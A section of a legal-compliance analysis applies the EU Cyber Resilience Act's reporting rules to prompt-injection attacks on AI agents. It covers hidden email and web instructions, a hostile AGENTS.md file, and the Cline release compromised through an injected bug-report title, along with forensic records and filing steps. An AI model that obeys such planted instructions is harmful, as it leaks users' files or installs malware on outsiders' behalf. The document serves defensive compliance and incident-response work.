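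A hidden instruction on a web page is also weak evidence about A's own assistant, because it is addressed to every agent that fetches the page. A can test the instruction on the assistant. If the assistant follows it, A has found a vulnerability and should check its records for customers whose assistants visited the page. If any of those assistants also followed the instruction, A has to notify.

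The hardest cases fall between an ignored instruction and a completed theft. Suppose B's model follows the stranger's email and returns a tool call that would send the contracts, but the user declines at A's confirmation step. On the wide reading, the product's susceptibility is itself a vulnerability, and the attacker has exploited it by steering the model. On the narrow reading, the attacker has not exploited a vulnerability, because A's safeguard around the model worked.

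The better view is that A does not have to notify in this case. Recital 68 refers to a breach, and the safeguard prevented one. Recital 74 also lists "near misses", events that could have become incidents, among the things manufacturers may report voluntarily. If manufacturers had to report every blocked injection, one with good safeguards would send the authorities far more notifications than one whose customers lost their files without noticing.

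This argument is weaker if the attack got further. In the email attack, A's program searched the documents folder before the model tried to send anything. Even if the user then declined to send the files, the program had already copied text from the contracts to B's servers. The attacker received nothing, but the assistant still used its access to private files on an outsider's instructions. A should consider notifying, although an authority might not insist on it.

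A voluntary report currently takes more effort than a mandatory one. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the reporting platform will accept voluntary notifications only in a later phase, so for now A would have to contact the national CSIRT or ENISA directly.

A vulnerability can be exploited without a tool call. On the wide reading, a stranger who gets a false bank account number into the assistant's summary has exploited the assistant, even if the user notices the error before paying. On the narrow reading, this counts as exploitation only if the assistant has a weakness in its own design.

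One successful attack on one customer is enough for a vulnerability to count as actively exploited, because Article 3(42) refers to "a malicious actor" and "a system" and sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the final guidance, the reporting duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. A must therefore notify even if the attacked customer was running a version of the assistant that A no longer supports.

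### Whose permission counts

The email attack happened without permission, even though the customer allowed the assistant to search files and send emails. The definition concerns permission for the exploitation, and the customer let the assistant act only on the customer's own behalf. Switching off confirmations reduces the number of questions the assistant asks, but does not give strangers the right to direct it.

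A user who injects prompts into their own agent is a different case. The Act does not define "system owner", but on a privately owned PC the owner must normally be the user. If that user types a prompt that makes the installed assistant ignore one of A's limits, the owner has agreed to what happens on the system.

This reasoning covers only the user's own system. Part of the assistant may run on a server that A owns or controls. If a customer uses a direct injection to obtain other customers' records from that server, A would have to notify, because the customer acted without A's permission and the breach affects other people. If the customer obtains only A's hidden instructions, A could argue that no user suffered a breach, although recital 68 also mentions breaches that affect "any other natural or legal persons".

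In a workplace, the system owner is usually the employer. An employee may have permission to use the assistant but not to prompt it into opening personnel files. An employee who does so out of curiosity clearly lacks permission, but whether they acted maliciously is debatable. If they sell the files, the malice is clear too.

An attacker may also get the user to approve the harmful action. If the confirmation box mentioned only a summary and not the attached contracts, the user did not approve sending the contracts. If the box listed the recipient and every attachment, A can argue that the safeguard worked and a person made the decision, as in ordinary fraud. An authority could answer that the box appeared only because the attacker had steered the model. The outcome then depends largely on whether an ordinary user could have recognised that the request was not part of the task.

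### Why an injection is hard to prove

After a conventional break-in, investigators may find a malicious program, a login from an unusual place or a crash in the affected software. A successful injection may leave none of these, and A's program records the harmful tool call in the same format as any other call.

The hostile text may also be gone by the time anyone looks. A website owner can change the page or show the instruction only to visitors that look like AI agents. A tool server can restore its original tool descriptions after an attack. An injected instruction can tell the assistant to delete the email that contained it. Many agents shorten long sessions by replacing earlier content with a summary, which may omit the instruction.

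Even if the text survives, the same input may not work twice, because language models usually choose among likely words at random and B may have updated its model since the attack. If an injection works in 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that 20 repetitions all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A would need 59 repetitions for a 95% chance of at least one success. A few failed tests are therefore weak evidence that no attack took place.

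A successful repetition shows that the text can steer the assistant, but not that it did so on the day in question. A can strengthen the test by repeating it with the hidden paragraph removed from the email. If the assistant sends files only when the paragraph is present, the cause is very likely the paragraph rather than a random error by the model.

Asking the model why it sent the files does not help much, because it will produce a plausible explanation from its input whether or not that explanation matches what caused the tool call.

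### Records that connect the text to the harm

The best evidence is a set of records that follows the attack from the incoming text to the outgoing data.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved content: emails, web pages, tool descriptions and tool results, with source and time | The hostile text reached the assistant | Whether the model followed it |
| The complete input and output of the model at each step | The text was in the sequence when the model requested the action | Whether the program carried out the request |
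| Tool calls and their results | The program carried out the action, with particular files and recipients | Whose instruction caused it |
| Approvals | Whether the program asked the user, what it displayed and how the user answered | Whether the user understood the request |
| Outgoing data | What left the system and where it went | Why it left |
| Versions of the model, the maker's instructions and the settings | Which configuration the attacker met, so that A can repeat the test fairly | Whether the attack happened |

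No single record is enough, but two or three that match can be convincing. Suppose the hidden paragraph contains an unusual email address, the tool call contains the same address, and the mail server's log shows a message to it with the contracts attached. If the user never typed the address and it appears nowhere else in the session, a random error could hardly explain the match. A would then have reliable evidence even if it never reproduced the attack.

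If A has lost the retrieved content, the remaining records may still be enough to decide whether the vulnerability was exploited. A tool call is suspicious if it sends private files to an address the user has never used during a request for a summary. If three customers' assistants did this on the same day after opening messages from one sender, A could reasonably conclude that the messages caused it.

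These records contain customers' mail and documents, so A should not collect them all on its own servers without good reason. The program can store them on the customer's computer, and the customer can share them after an attack. A can also keep a digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the contents) of each item the assistant fetches. The fingerprint can confirm that a surviving copy of an email matches the one the assistant processed, but it cannot restore a lost one. Wherever A keeps the records, the assistant should not be able to change them, because an injected instruction could make it erase the evidence.

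From December 2027, Annex I will require products to record and monitor relevant internal activity, such as access to data, and to let users opt out. Until then, the Act does not require A to keep such records. This gives manufacturers an incentive to record little, because they will then rarely find reliable evidence of exploitation. Ruohonen and Timmers' worry about underreporting is especially relevant to injections, because the manufacturer's records are often the only ones that show what the model did.

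A manufacturer should also record when the evidence became convincing, because the reporting deadlines run from then. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the reporting platform opened without a field for when a manufacturer became aware of an actively exploited vulnerability.

### Injection attacks outside the laboratory

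Most public evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns planted text. The broadest count is a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, which Google's security team published in April 2026. The team searched the archive for typical injection phrases, sorted the results with a language model and checked the candidates by hand. Many were pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries, or notices meant to keep AI agents away. A smaller group aimed to steal data or destroy files. This malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the team saw little sign of sophisticated attacks. Such a scan cannot detect whether an agent followed the instructions it finds.

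Later reports point to more determined criminals. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites where the security company Zscaler found hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection by August. Both reports are good evidence of intent, but to show exploitation, an investigator would also need a victim whose agent paid. Transactions in many cryptocurrencies are public, so if the hidden text names an account, anyone can check whether money arrived there. The agent's records would still have to show that the agent, not a person, sent it.

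According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the company Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file in the downloads folder of a customer's machine. Coding agents treat files with this name as project instructions. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it told the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. Forever Security reported that it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The researchers later reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

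The researchers had the file containing the hostile text but could not determine how it reached the folder. They assumed that the browser had picked it up from a compromised website. Their tests show that the file works, but exploitation under the Act depends on what the customer's own agent did before the researchers intervened. If the agent had started to install the malware, there was probably exploitation, but if the researchers found the file before any agent opened it, there was only an attempt.

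The researchers also argued that agents are designed to follow such files, so the companies have nothing to patch. The companies may still have to report, because the definition of active exploitation does not depend on a patch. On the narrow reading, however, a manufacturer could argue that its product has no vulnerability. An authority could answer that treating a file from the downloads folder as trusted instructions is itself a design weakness.

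An attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, succeeded more clearly. In February 2026 an attacker published a tampered version, which users downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. The researcher Adnan Khan attributes the theft of the publishing credentials to an instruction planted in a bug report, which an AI agent in Cline's development process followed. Because the attack went through the manufacturer's systems and not through a weakness in the copies customers were running, it may count as a severe incident rather than an actively exploited vulnerability.

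The small number of cases, a single victim and one compromised development process, does not show that injections rarely succeed. Outsiders can count planted instructions on public pages, but only the manufacturer and its customer can see whether an agent obeyed one, and neither has much reason to publish this. When Microsoft stated that it knew of no customers affected by EchoLeak, the email attack on its Copilot assistant, outsiders could not check the claim.

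Mandatory notifications could improve the evidence, although the authorities keep them confidential. ENISA must report on trends every two years, and its first report is due by September 2028, within 24 months of the reporting duty taking effect.

### Exploitation known before 11 September 2026

A manufacturer does not have to report exploitation that it knew about before the duty's start date of 11 September 2026. ENISA derives this rule from the European Commission's FAQs, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final guidance contains it too. If the manufacturer learns of the exploitation on or after that date, it must notify, even if it has known about the underlying weakness for years. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* summarises the boundary as "knowledge rather than existence". Manufacturers do not have to search their old records for past attacks.

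The duty to notify therefore depends on when A became aware of the attack, not on when it happened. If a stranger used an email to take a customer's files in July 2026, A must notify if it found out in October, but not if it found out in August. A company that relies on earlier knowledge should be able to show that it had reliable evidence before September. A vague complaint in August that A confirmed only in October is not enough, because A became aware in October.

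The rule is harder to apply if attacks continue. Suppose A learned in August that an attacker had used an injected email to take one customer's files, and another customer suffers the same attack in October. Read literally, the exemption covers the vulnerability and not just the August attack, so A would not have to notify. But the authorities would then receive no warning of ongoing attacks, which the reporting duty is meant to provide. A should still notify, since doing so takes little effort and a court might not accept the literal reading.

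How A counts its vulnerabilities also affects the result. If A treats the model's susceptibility to injected instructions as one vulnerability, knowing of a single attack before September would exempt A from notifying any later injection against the assistant, by any route. That would make the duty meaningless for A's product. It makes more sense to count each route separately, much as the CVE rules treat a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness. The missing confirmation for emails is then one vulnerability, and a leak through image addresses is another. If an attacker first uses the image route in October, A has a new duty to notify, whatever it knew about the email route in August.

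How the vulnerabilities are counted also matters after a first notification. According to ENISA, a manufacturer submits only one notification for each actively exploited vulnerability. A second victim of the email route would therefore not require a new notification, but the first victim of the image route would.

### Six situations involving A's assistant

The table assumes that the Act covers the assistant and that the weakness in question is a vulnerability.

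| Situation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher makes a test copy of the assistant send out files and tells A | Not reportable | The researcher acted in good faith, and there is no evidence of malicious use |
| A website contains hidden instructions for AI agents, and no record shows that a customer's assistant obeyed them | Not reportable | The text proves an attempt, not exploitation |
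| In October 2026, A finds records showing that a stranger's email took one customer's files in July | Reportable | One attack is enough, and A learned of it after the duty began |
| The model follows a stranger's email, but the user rejects the request to send the files | Disputed | The attacker steered the model, but the safeguard prevented a breach |
| A user gets the assistant on their own PC to ignore A's limits, and nobody else's data is affected | Not reportable | The system's owner agreed to it |
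| A knew in August 2026 that attackers were using the email route, and another customer falls victim in October | Disputed | The exemption may cover the whole vulnerability or only the attacks A already knew about |

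## Checking whether the event is a severe incident instead

Company A may have to report an attack even if it finds no actively exploited vulnerability in its assistant. Article 14(3) of the Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report "any severe incident having an impact on the security of the product". This duty matters most when an attacker manipulates an AI agent that the manufacturer uses in its own development, because the weakness is then not in anything customers bought.

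### What makes an incident severe

The Act uses the NIS 2 Directive's definition of an incident, which is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A flaw that nobody has exploited is not an incident, however dangerous it is. Under Article 14(5), an incident is severe if it meets either of two conditions.

Under the data limb, an incident is severe if it "negatively affects or is capable of negatively affecting" the product's ability to protect "sensitive or important data or functions". The Act does not define these words. The security firm Compass Security counts login details, cryptographic keys, personal data and confidential user data as sensitive data, and access control and communication as important functions. In A's assistant, this reading would cover the customer's contracts, the sending of mail and probably the confirmation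 step.

Under the code limb, an incident is severe if it leads to, or is "capable of leading to", malicious code entering or running in the product or a user's network and systems.

The words "capable of" set a lower bar than the one for exploited vulnerabilities, where A needs reliable evidence that an attacker succeeded. If an intruder steals the key with which A signs its updates, A has to report the theft even if no customer has received a false update yet. The incident does not have to involve a malicious actor. The early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects unlawful or malicious acts, a requirement that would be pointless if only attacks counted. If A's own release agent misreads a note in the project files and publishes a version without the confirmation step, the event probably qualifies even though nobody attacked A.

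The European Commission's March draft guidance is harder to reconcile with the words "capable of" in Article 14(5). It treats a manufacturer as aware once it is reasonably certain that a severe incident has occurred and has compromised the product's security. Read strictly, this would let A wait to report a stolen key until someone used it. Article 14(5) is binding and the draft was not, so A should report the theft.

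### Attacks on customers and attacks on the manufacturer

The email attack on A's customer seems to meet the data limb of Article 14(5), since a stranger obtained confidential files through the assistant. But recital 68 describes severe incidents as ones that affect "the development, production or maintenance processes of the manufacturer", and gives the example of an attacker who gets malicious code into the channel for security updates. Article 14(5) does not repeat this restriction.

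The restriction still makes sense because, without it, almost every serious exploited vulnerability would also be a severe incident, and the separate rules for vulnerabilities would have little purpose. SAFECode follows the recital in its triage questions, asking whether attackers have compromised the source code, the build pipeline or the update mechanism. Compass Security adds that an incident inside the manufacturer's environment matters only if it could reach products in use.

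The email attack should therefore be reported through the vulnerability route, but an authority could still fall back on the wording of the data limb in Article 14(5). If A argued that it had nothing to report because model-level susceptibility is not a vulnerability, the authority could answer that customers' files left through the product, which the data limb covers on its face. A would then have to win both arguments to justify not reporting.

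It is also unclear whether a planted instruction in plain English is "malicious code". It works much like code, since it makes a computer do what the attacker wants, but the Act uses "computer code" in its definition of software, and few people would call a sentence in an email computer code. The answer rarely decides a case. If the planted text makes an agent download malware, the malware meets the code limb, and if the text only makes the agent reveal files, the question is whether the event meets the data limb.

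An attack can be severe even if it involves no code. Suppose A has an internal agent that reads customer feedback and edits the standing instructions that A's server sends to every copy of the assistant. A stranger submits feedback containing a hidden request, and the agent adds an instruction to copy outgoing mail to an outside address. This affects A's maintenance process and puts every customer's mail at risk, so A has to report it under the data limb, even if A withdraws the instruction before any assistant acts on it.

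### The Cline release of February 2026

The attack on the open-source coding agent Cline is the best-documented case of attackers reaching a manufacturer's release channel through an AI agent. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's own account.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. It used Anthropic's Claude model, could run commands, and processed reports from anyone with a GitHub account. The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with the nightly job that built new releases. An attacker could put instructions in a bug report's title to make the agent flood the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, and then plant altered ones. The nightly job would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

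The researcher Adnan Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan made it public on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. The developers also began replacing their credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The exposed token kept working, and on 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

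Rizwan dates the release to 3:26 a.m. Pacific time and the corrected version to 11:23 a.m., so the tampered version was current for just under eight hours. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, an outside analysis, puts the end of that period at 11:30. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a security blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected developers may be lower than the headline suggests, because one machine can download a package repeatedly and automated systems also install packages.

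The link to prompt injection is strong but not fully documented. LWN's source says outright that the attacker got the token by injecting a prompt into a bug report's title. Rizwan more cautiously describes what an attacker could have done and credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly jobs. This gap does not affect the reporting duty, because a severe incident requires no proof of how the intruder got in.

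### What Cline would owe today

Cline did not have to report the event in February because the reporting duty had not yet begun. If the same thing happened now, the company would have to establish whether it is the tool's manufacturer. The tool is open source, but Cline's website also advertises pricing and an enterprise version. If the tool helps sell these paid products, as seems likely, the company is a manufacturer even though the tool is free.

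According to Orrick, if the free tool were instead a "community version" nearly identical to a paid edition, the Commission's guidance would treat the company as an open-source steward for the free version. The company's reporting duties for that version would then begin only on 11 December 2027. A company should not rely on this exception unless it can show that its free tool is such a version.

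The severe-incident route was made for this situation. The vulnerability route does not fit because the attacker did not exploit a weakness in the copies that customers were running. Orrick reports that the final guidance excludes build pipelines and the infrastructure for distributing security updates from a product's remote data processing. A flaw in Cline's bug-sorting agent was therefore not a flaw in Cline's product.

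Which limb applies depends partly on how one describes the tampered release. It contained one added line, which installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. Rizwan maintains that Cline delivered no malicious code, because OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project and the rest of the package was unchanged. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, also calls OpenClaw non-malicious. But OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, is titled "Malicious code in cline (npm)".

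Both descriptions are defensible. OpenClaw is harmless to someone who wants it, but an intruder installed it on other people's computers without asking them. The company would have the duty either way, because whoever held the token could have published anything to the tool's users, so the incident was capable of leading to the introduction of malicious code.

If the same events happened today on the same timetable, Cline would become aware of the incident no later than 11:23 on 17 February. Its early warning would be due by the same time on 18 February and the fuller notification by 20 February. If it filed that notification on the last day, the final report would be due by 20 March. It would also have to inform the users who had installed version 2.3.0.

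However, the deadlines could start earlier. Khan's report on 1 January described only a flaw, so it would not have triggered the duty. If the company had also learned on 9 February that someone had already broken into the nightly jobs, it would have known of an incident that put its publishing credentials at risk. The early warning would then have been due on 10 February, a week before the tampered release.

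Anthropic's position is separate because the program that ran Claude inside Cline's build process was Anthropic's. If that program counts as a product and "vulnerability" is read widely, an attacker may have exploited its susceptibility to injected instructions. Anthropic could object that Cline had opened the agent to every GitHub user and given it command-line access. As with a user who switches confirmations off, the outcome would depend on whether Anthropic could foresee such settings.

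### The hostile tool server postmark-mcp

The postmark-mcp package was a tool server that let AI agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. It sent the emails as the agents asked, but it also secretly copied each one to an outside address, which required no prompt injection.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that a developer called "phanpak" uploaded postmark-mcp to npm on 15 September 2025 and added malicious code two days later, in version 1.0.16. The package imitated a genuine Postmark library. Plushcap's *Information Regarding Malicious "postmark-mcp" Package*, a summary of Postmark's statement, says the developer built trust over 15 earlier versions, although ThaiCERT's dates leave only two days for this. According to Paubox, an email security company, users downloaded the package 1,643 times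 before npm removed it. The number of victims may differ, partly because that total may include downloads of the harmless versions.

Postmark is not the manufacturer, because it neither developed nor marketed the package, and its own services were unaffected, so it would have no duty to report. The developer marketed the package and is the closest to a manufacturer, but it is doubtful that a free package used for theft is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", as the Act requires. No outsider compromised the developer's processes either. In practice, the developer will not report their own theft to the authorities.

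Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) classifies the package as embedded malicious code and also lists no CVE ID for it, as expected under the CVE rules.

The duty can instead fall on a company that builds agents. Suppose A had bundled postmark-mcp with its assistant and shipped version 1.0.16 to its customers in an update today. A would have delivered malicious code in its own product, through its own production process, so the code limb would apply. The data limb would also apply, because the package copied confidential mail. A would have to notify within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain of this, even if it could not yet name a customer whose mail had been copied. Every other maker that had shipped that version would have to notify for its own product.

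If A noticed the hostile code in a test build and discarded it, the code could no longer reach customers. The event is then a near miss, which A may report voluntarily.

A would probably not have to report if a customer had found the package on npm and connected it to the assistant. Malicious code did run on a user's system, as the code limb requires, but the event did not affect A's development, production or maintenance. The argument against reporting is weaker if A runs a marketplace of tool servers inside the assistant and listed the package there. An authority could see the listing as part of how A maintains its product, and the customer would have installed the server on A's recommendation. A should report in that case.

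### Choosing the route

| | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone has exploited a weakness in the product itself | An event, typically in the manufacturer's own processes, affects or could affect the product's security |
| Proof | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor succeeded | Reasonable certainty that the incident happened; capacity for serious harm is enough |
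| Malicious actor | Required | Not required |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

Sometimes both reporting routes apply. Suppose A's developers use their own assistant, a stranger's email makes it send out the key for signing updates, and the stranger then publishes a fake update. A should file one notification for the exploited vulnerability in the assistant and another for the severe incident in the release channel.

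An event can also meet both definitions. If A's bundled tool server contains a hostile function, one could call the function either a weakness that its author exploited or malicious code that entered A's product. Article 14 does not rank the two duties, and the filer must choose one type for each notification on ENISA's platform. The early deadlines are the same for both types, so A should not spend the first 24 hours on classification. It can pick the type it has better evidence for, because the filer can change the type at the 72-hour stage, according to ENISA's glossary.

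It is unsettled whether A must then file a second notification. Articles 14(1) and 14(3) impose separate obligations, so a strict authority could expect two. A cautious manufacturer would file both and refer to the other in each. If it files only one, it should at least meet the earlier of the two final deadlines. For example, if A releases a safeguard on the third day and files its 72-hour notification the same day, the vulnerability report is due on day 17 and the incident report about two weeks after that. If there is no safeguard, only the incident report has a fixed due date.

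The classification also affects who sees the details. Under Article 17(2), a CSIRT can inform the public about a severe incident, or require the manufacturer to do so, where the public needs to know. In particularly exceptional circumstances, a manufacturer can ask to keep the full details of an exploited vulnerability from ENISA for a time, but cyberresilienceact.eu (2026) notes that the platform has no such option for severe incidents. A manufacturer that wants this protection for an unpatched weakness must therefore report it as an exploited vulnerability, and needs evidence to support that classification.

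## Filing the early warning, the notification and the final report

Company A's first deadline is 24 hours after it becomes aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, so it needs to know exactly when it became aware.

### When the clock starts

The Act does not define awareness. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a manufacturer that hears of a suspicious event must assess it immediately, and becomes aware once it is reasonably certain from this initial assessment that the event is reportable. Jones Day (2026) reports that the final guidance uses the same test.

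According to Orrick, the final guidance ties this test to two older texts, a recital in the 2024 implementing rules for NIS 2 and the European data protection authorities' guidelines on reporting data breaches. Those guidelines allow a short investigation before a company counts as aware. A can therefore run one procedure for all three laws, but the deadlines may start at different times. If the model mistakenly sends personal data to the wrong person, that is a breach under the GDPR. It would not be an actively exploited vulnerability under the Act, because that requires a malicious actor, so A would have to report it under the Act only if it qualified as a severe incident.

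A customer's complaint that the assistant "did something odd" does not by itself make A aware of anything reportable. A still has to begin its assessment at once, by asking what the assistant did and whether the customer can share the session's records.

If the records show only that the assistant sent contracts to an unknown address, it is debatable whether A is aware of an attack. That could be a random error, although a model rarely produces a stranger's working address by chance. If the records also contain an email with a hidden paragraph naming that address, A is aware. A should not delay the early warning until it has reproduced the attack, which could take dozens of attempts, or until model supplier B has explained why its model followed the hidden instructions.

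The draft sets no maximum length for the assessment. If A leaves a complaint unread in the support queue, the words "becomes aware" give it some basis for arguing that it was not yet aware. But an authority could reply that this would make the duty to assess immediately worthless, and that A should count as aware from the time a prompt assessment would have given it the answer. A's support staff therefore need a simple rule, such as passing on any complaint that the assistant sent, deleted, bought or changed something without being asked.

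B may notice an attack before A does, because the planted text passes through B's servers. B's knowledge does not start the time limits for A's reports, but A's customers are better protected if A learns of the attack early. In a briefing on Mondaq (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring recommends contracts that require suppliers and customers to tell the manufacturer about vulnerabilities and incidents.

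### Recording the moment of awareness

According to ENISA's glossary of the form's fields, the field for when a filer became aware of an exploited vulnerability would not be available until the platform's next release. For severe incidents, the form had a field for the time of detection, which may be earlier than the time the filer became aware. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* reports that the platform was upgraded to version 1.3 on 4 November and that the documentation was still being updated, so filers may now find the awareness field.

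ENISA labels the field as the time of becoming aware of the exploited vulnerability but explains it as the time when someone "first detected the vulnerability". If a researcher told A about the missing confirmation step in June and an attacker first exploited it in November, entering June would make the report look five months late. A should enter the time in November when it learned of the exploitation and mention the researcher's report in the summary.

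The manufacturer has to prove from its own records when it became aware, as cyberresilienceact.eu points out. Crowell & Moring suggest an incident log with the time of awareness, the decision on how to classify the event and a record of each submission. For an injection case, the log should also show why A was not certain earlier. An entry such as "11:30, files sent to unknown address, cause unknown, requested the session's emails" is more convincing than a time reconstructed a month later. A can also state the time of awareness in the summary, which is mandatory in the first filing and allows 4,000 characters.

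The platform's deadline reminders are unreliable. ENISA explained in its FAQ of 15 October that the 72-hour counter showed a due date 48 hours after the early warning. A company that filed its warning two hours after becoming aware would see its notification marked overdue at 50 hours, with 22 hours left. ENISA planned to correct this in a later release.

### What each filing contains

Article 14(2) sets the content for exploited vulnerabilities, and Article 14(4) does so for severe incidents.

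| Filing | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning, within 24 hours of awareness | The EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available | The same, and whether the manufacturer suspects unlawful or malicious acts |
| Notification, within 72 hours of awareness | General information on the product, the exploit and the vulnerability; measures taken; measures users can take; how sensitive the information is | General information on the incident; an initial assessment; the same details on measures and sensitivity |
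| Final report | Severity and impact; any information on the attacker; details of the security update or other corrective measures | Severity and impact; the likely threat or root cause; measures applied and still under way |

The early warning, the notification and the final report are each due "without undue delay" or by a fixed limit, so a company that has the facts after three hours should not wait until the 24-hour limit to send the early warning. The receiving CSIRT can also ask for an intermediate report.

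The platform's early warning form requires a title, a summary, and the product's name and version in addition to what the Act requires, but cyberresilienceact.eu describes the mandatory part as short. A does not have to explain the attack at this stage. It could write that versions 4.0 to 4.2 of the assistant sent a customer's files to an outsider after processing an email with hidden instructions, and that the investigation continues.

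A's version number does not fully identify the agent, because B can change the model while that number stays the same. A should therefore name the model and the relevant settings in the summary or in the optional field for the affected component. The CVE field is also optional, and A leaves it empty if no ID exists.

At the 72-hour stage, the form requires a description of the vulnerability and of how the known exploit works. ENISA advises manufacturers to leave out unverified claims about who was responsible. A can explain that the model followed text in an email and that the program sent attachments without approval. Copying the planted paragraph into the form would add little and would give a working attack to everyone with access to the file. A must also fill in the fields for measures taken and measures users can take, even if only to state that there are none yet.

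Under Article 14, a manufacturer need not repeat information it has already provided, but in practice it still has to file the stages in order. According to ENISA's *CRA SRP guidance*, a user can submit the notification only after the early warning, and the final report only after both. The reporting platform copies earlier answers forward, so a company that has finished its investigation on the first day can complete the later forms quickly.

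A can update its notification until it submits the final report, after which the platform locks the entry.

### Choosing the CSIRT

A files with the CSIRT of the country where it has its main establishment, which the Act defines as the place where it mainly takes decisions about its products' cybersecurity. If A's headquarters are in Dublin but the team that decides on security fixes is in Munich, A should file with the German CSIRT. Crowell & Moring expect the main establishment of most companies to be an engineering site, not the head office. They add that neither the Commission nor ENISA has published a list of factors for determining it. If a company cannot tell where it takes these decisions, its main establishment is in the country where it has the establishment with the most employees.

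For a manufacturer without a main establishment in the EU, ENISA gives an order of fallbacks:

1. The country where its authorised representative acts for the largest number of its products.
2. The country where an importer places the largest number on the market.
3. The country where a distributor makes the largest number available.
4. The country with the most users.

A company based outside the EU whose customers download an agent directly from its website will often have no representative, importer or distributor, so it needs to know where its users are.

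If A picks the wrong CSIRT, that CSIRT may invalidate the notification, and A then has to resubmit it to the right one. ENISA does not explain whether the first submission still counts towards the deadline. A should write down its reasons for choosing a CSIRT before it has anything to report, and keep the confirmation email for each submission.

### Using the platform

ENISA calls employees who file on a manufacturer's behalf "assigned representatives". The term refers to a type of account, not to the authorised representative that a foreign manufacturer may appoint under the Act. Each employee needs a personal account on EU Login, the European Commission's sign-in system, with a second authentication step. A manufacturer can have one primary representative and up to 20 secondary ones.

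ENISA advises manufacturers to register only when they have something to report, to limit the CSIRTs' workload. A company that follows this advice may have only one employee who can file during the first night, because the CSIRT must verify the primary representative's link to the company before that person can invite colleagues. An unverified representative can submit up to 20 notifications, but only the person who wrote a draft can see it. Several employees should at least have working EU Login accounts in advance, and whoever registers should keep the text of each draft where colleagues can find it. A company that sells widely used agents has a good reason to register early, which ENISA's advice does not prohibit.

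The platform opened in English only and without a programming interface, so an employee has to type each notification into a web form. If the platform is down, the manufacturer files once it is back, and can contact its CSIRT directly in urgent cases. Article 14 does not extend the deadline for an outage, so A should keep proof of the outage.

Only the CSIRT can close a mistaken notification, at the manufacturer's request. If A reports an injection and later finds that the model picked the wrong recipient without one, A can ask the CSIRT to close the notification. Under the Act, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability. These rules favour filing when the evidence is good but incomplete.

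As of early December 2026, ENISA does not seem to have published any figures on notifications, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has reported an injection attack.

### Which measure starts the 14 days

The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure is available". For an ordinary coding error, that period usually starts the day the manufacturer releases a patch. For prompt injection, the manufacturer may introduce several partial safeguards over weeks, and none of them will stop the model from following planted text.

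A mitigating measure starts the period for filing the final report, just as a corrective one does, although official summaries leave it out. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* mentions only "a corrective measure (e.g. patch)", and the European Commission's reporting page mentions only "a corrective measure". If only corrections counted, a company that regarded its model's susceptibility as the vulnerability could delay the final report for years. Article 14(2) gives the shorter version some support, because it requires the final report to describe "the security update or other corrective measures". But this list of contents cannot override the plain words of the deadline, which include mitigating measures and which ENISA's FAQ gives in full.

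Narrowing a permission is the easiest case. If A releases an update that requires approval before the assistant sends anything to a new recipient, it has removed the weakness it reported, even though B's model has not changed. In its FAQs, the European Commission treats even disabling a vulnerable interface as a security update.

Advice to users probably counts as well, because ENISA's glossary gives "a security update or user guidance" as examples of an effective measure to reduce risk. An email telling customers how to switch off the assistant's access to their mail would then start the 14 days, even if A releases its update much later.

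Filters are harder to classify. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 20% to 1% mitigates the vulnerability, even though some attacks will still succeed. One that blocks only the attacker's address or the exact wording of the email does very little, because the attacker can change both within minutes. A could reasonably argue that such a block is not a measure against the vulnerability. But A will probably have listed it under "measures taken" in its 72-hour notification, so denying two weeks later that it was one would look odd.

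The safest course is for A to count the deadline for its final report from the first measure it has described to the authorities as reducing the risk. But A may then have to file the report while it is still building a better safeguard, and it cannot edit the entry afterwards. It can describe the remaining risk and the planned work in the report, then tell the CSIRT directly once the better safeguard is released.

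A measure is "available" when customers can get it. A change on A's own server is available as soon as it takes effect. An update to the installed program is available when A releases it, even if some customers install it months later. An improved model from B helps A's customers only once the assistant uses it.

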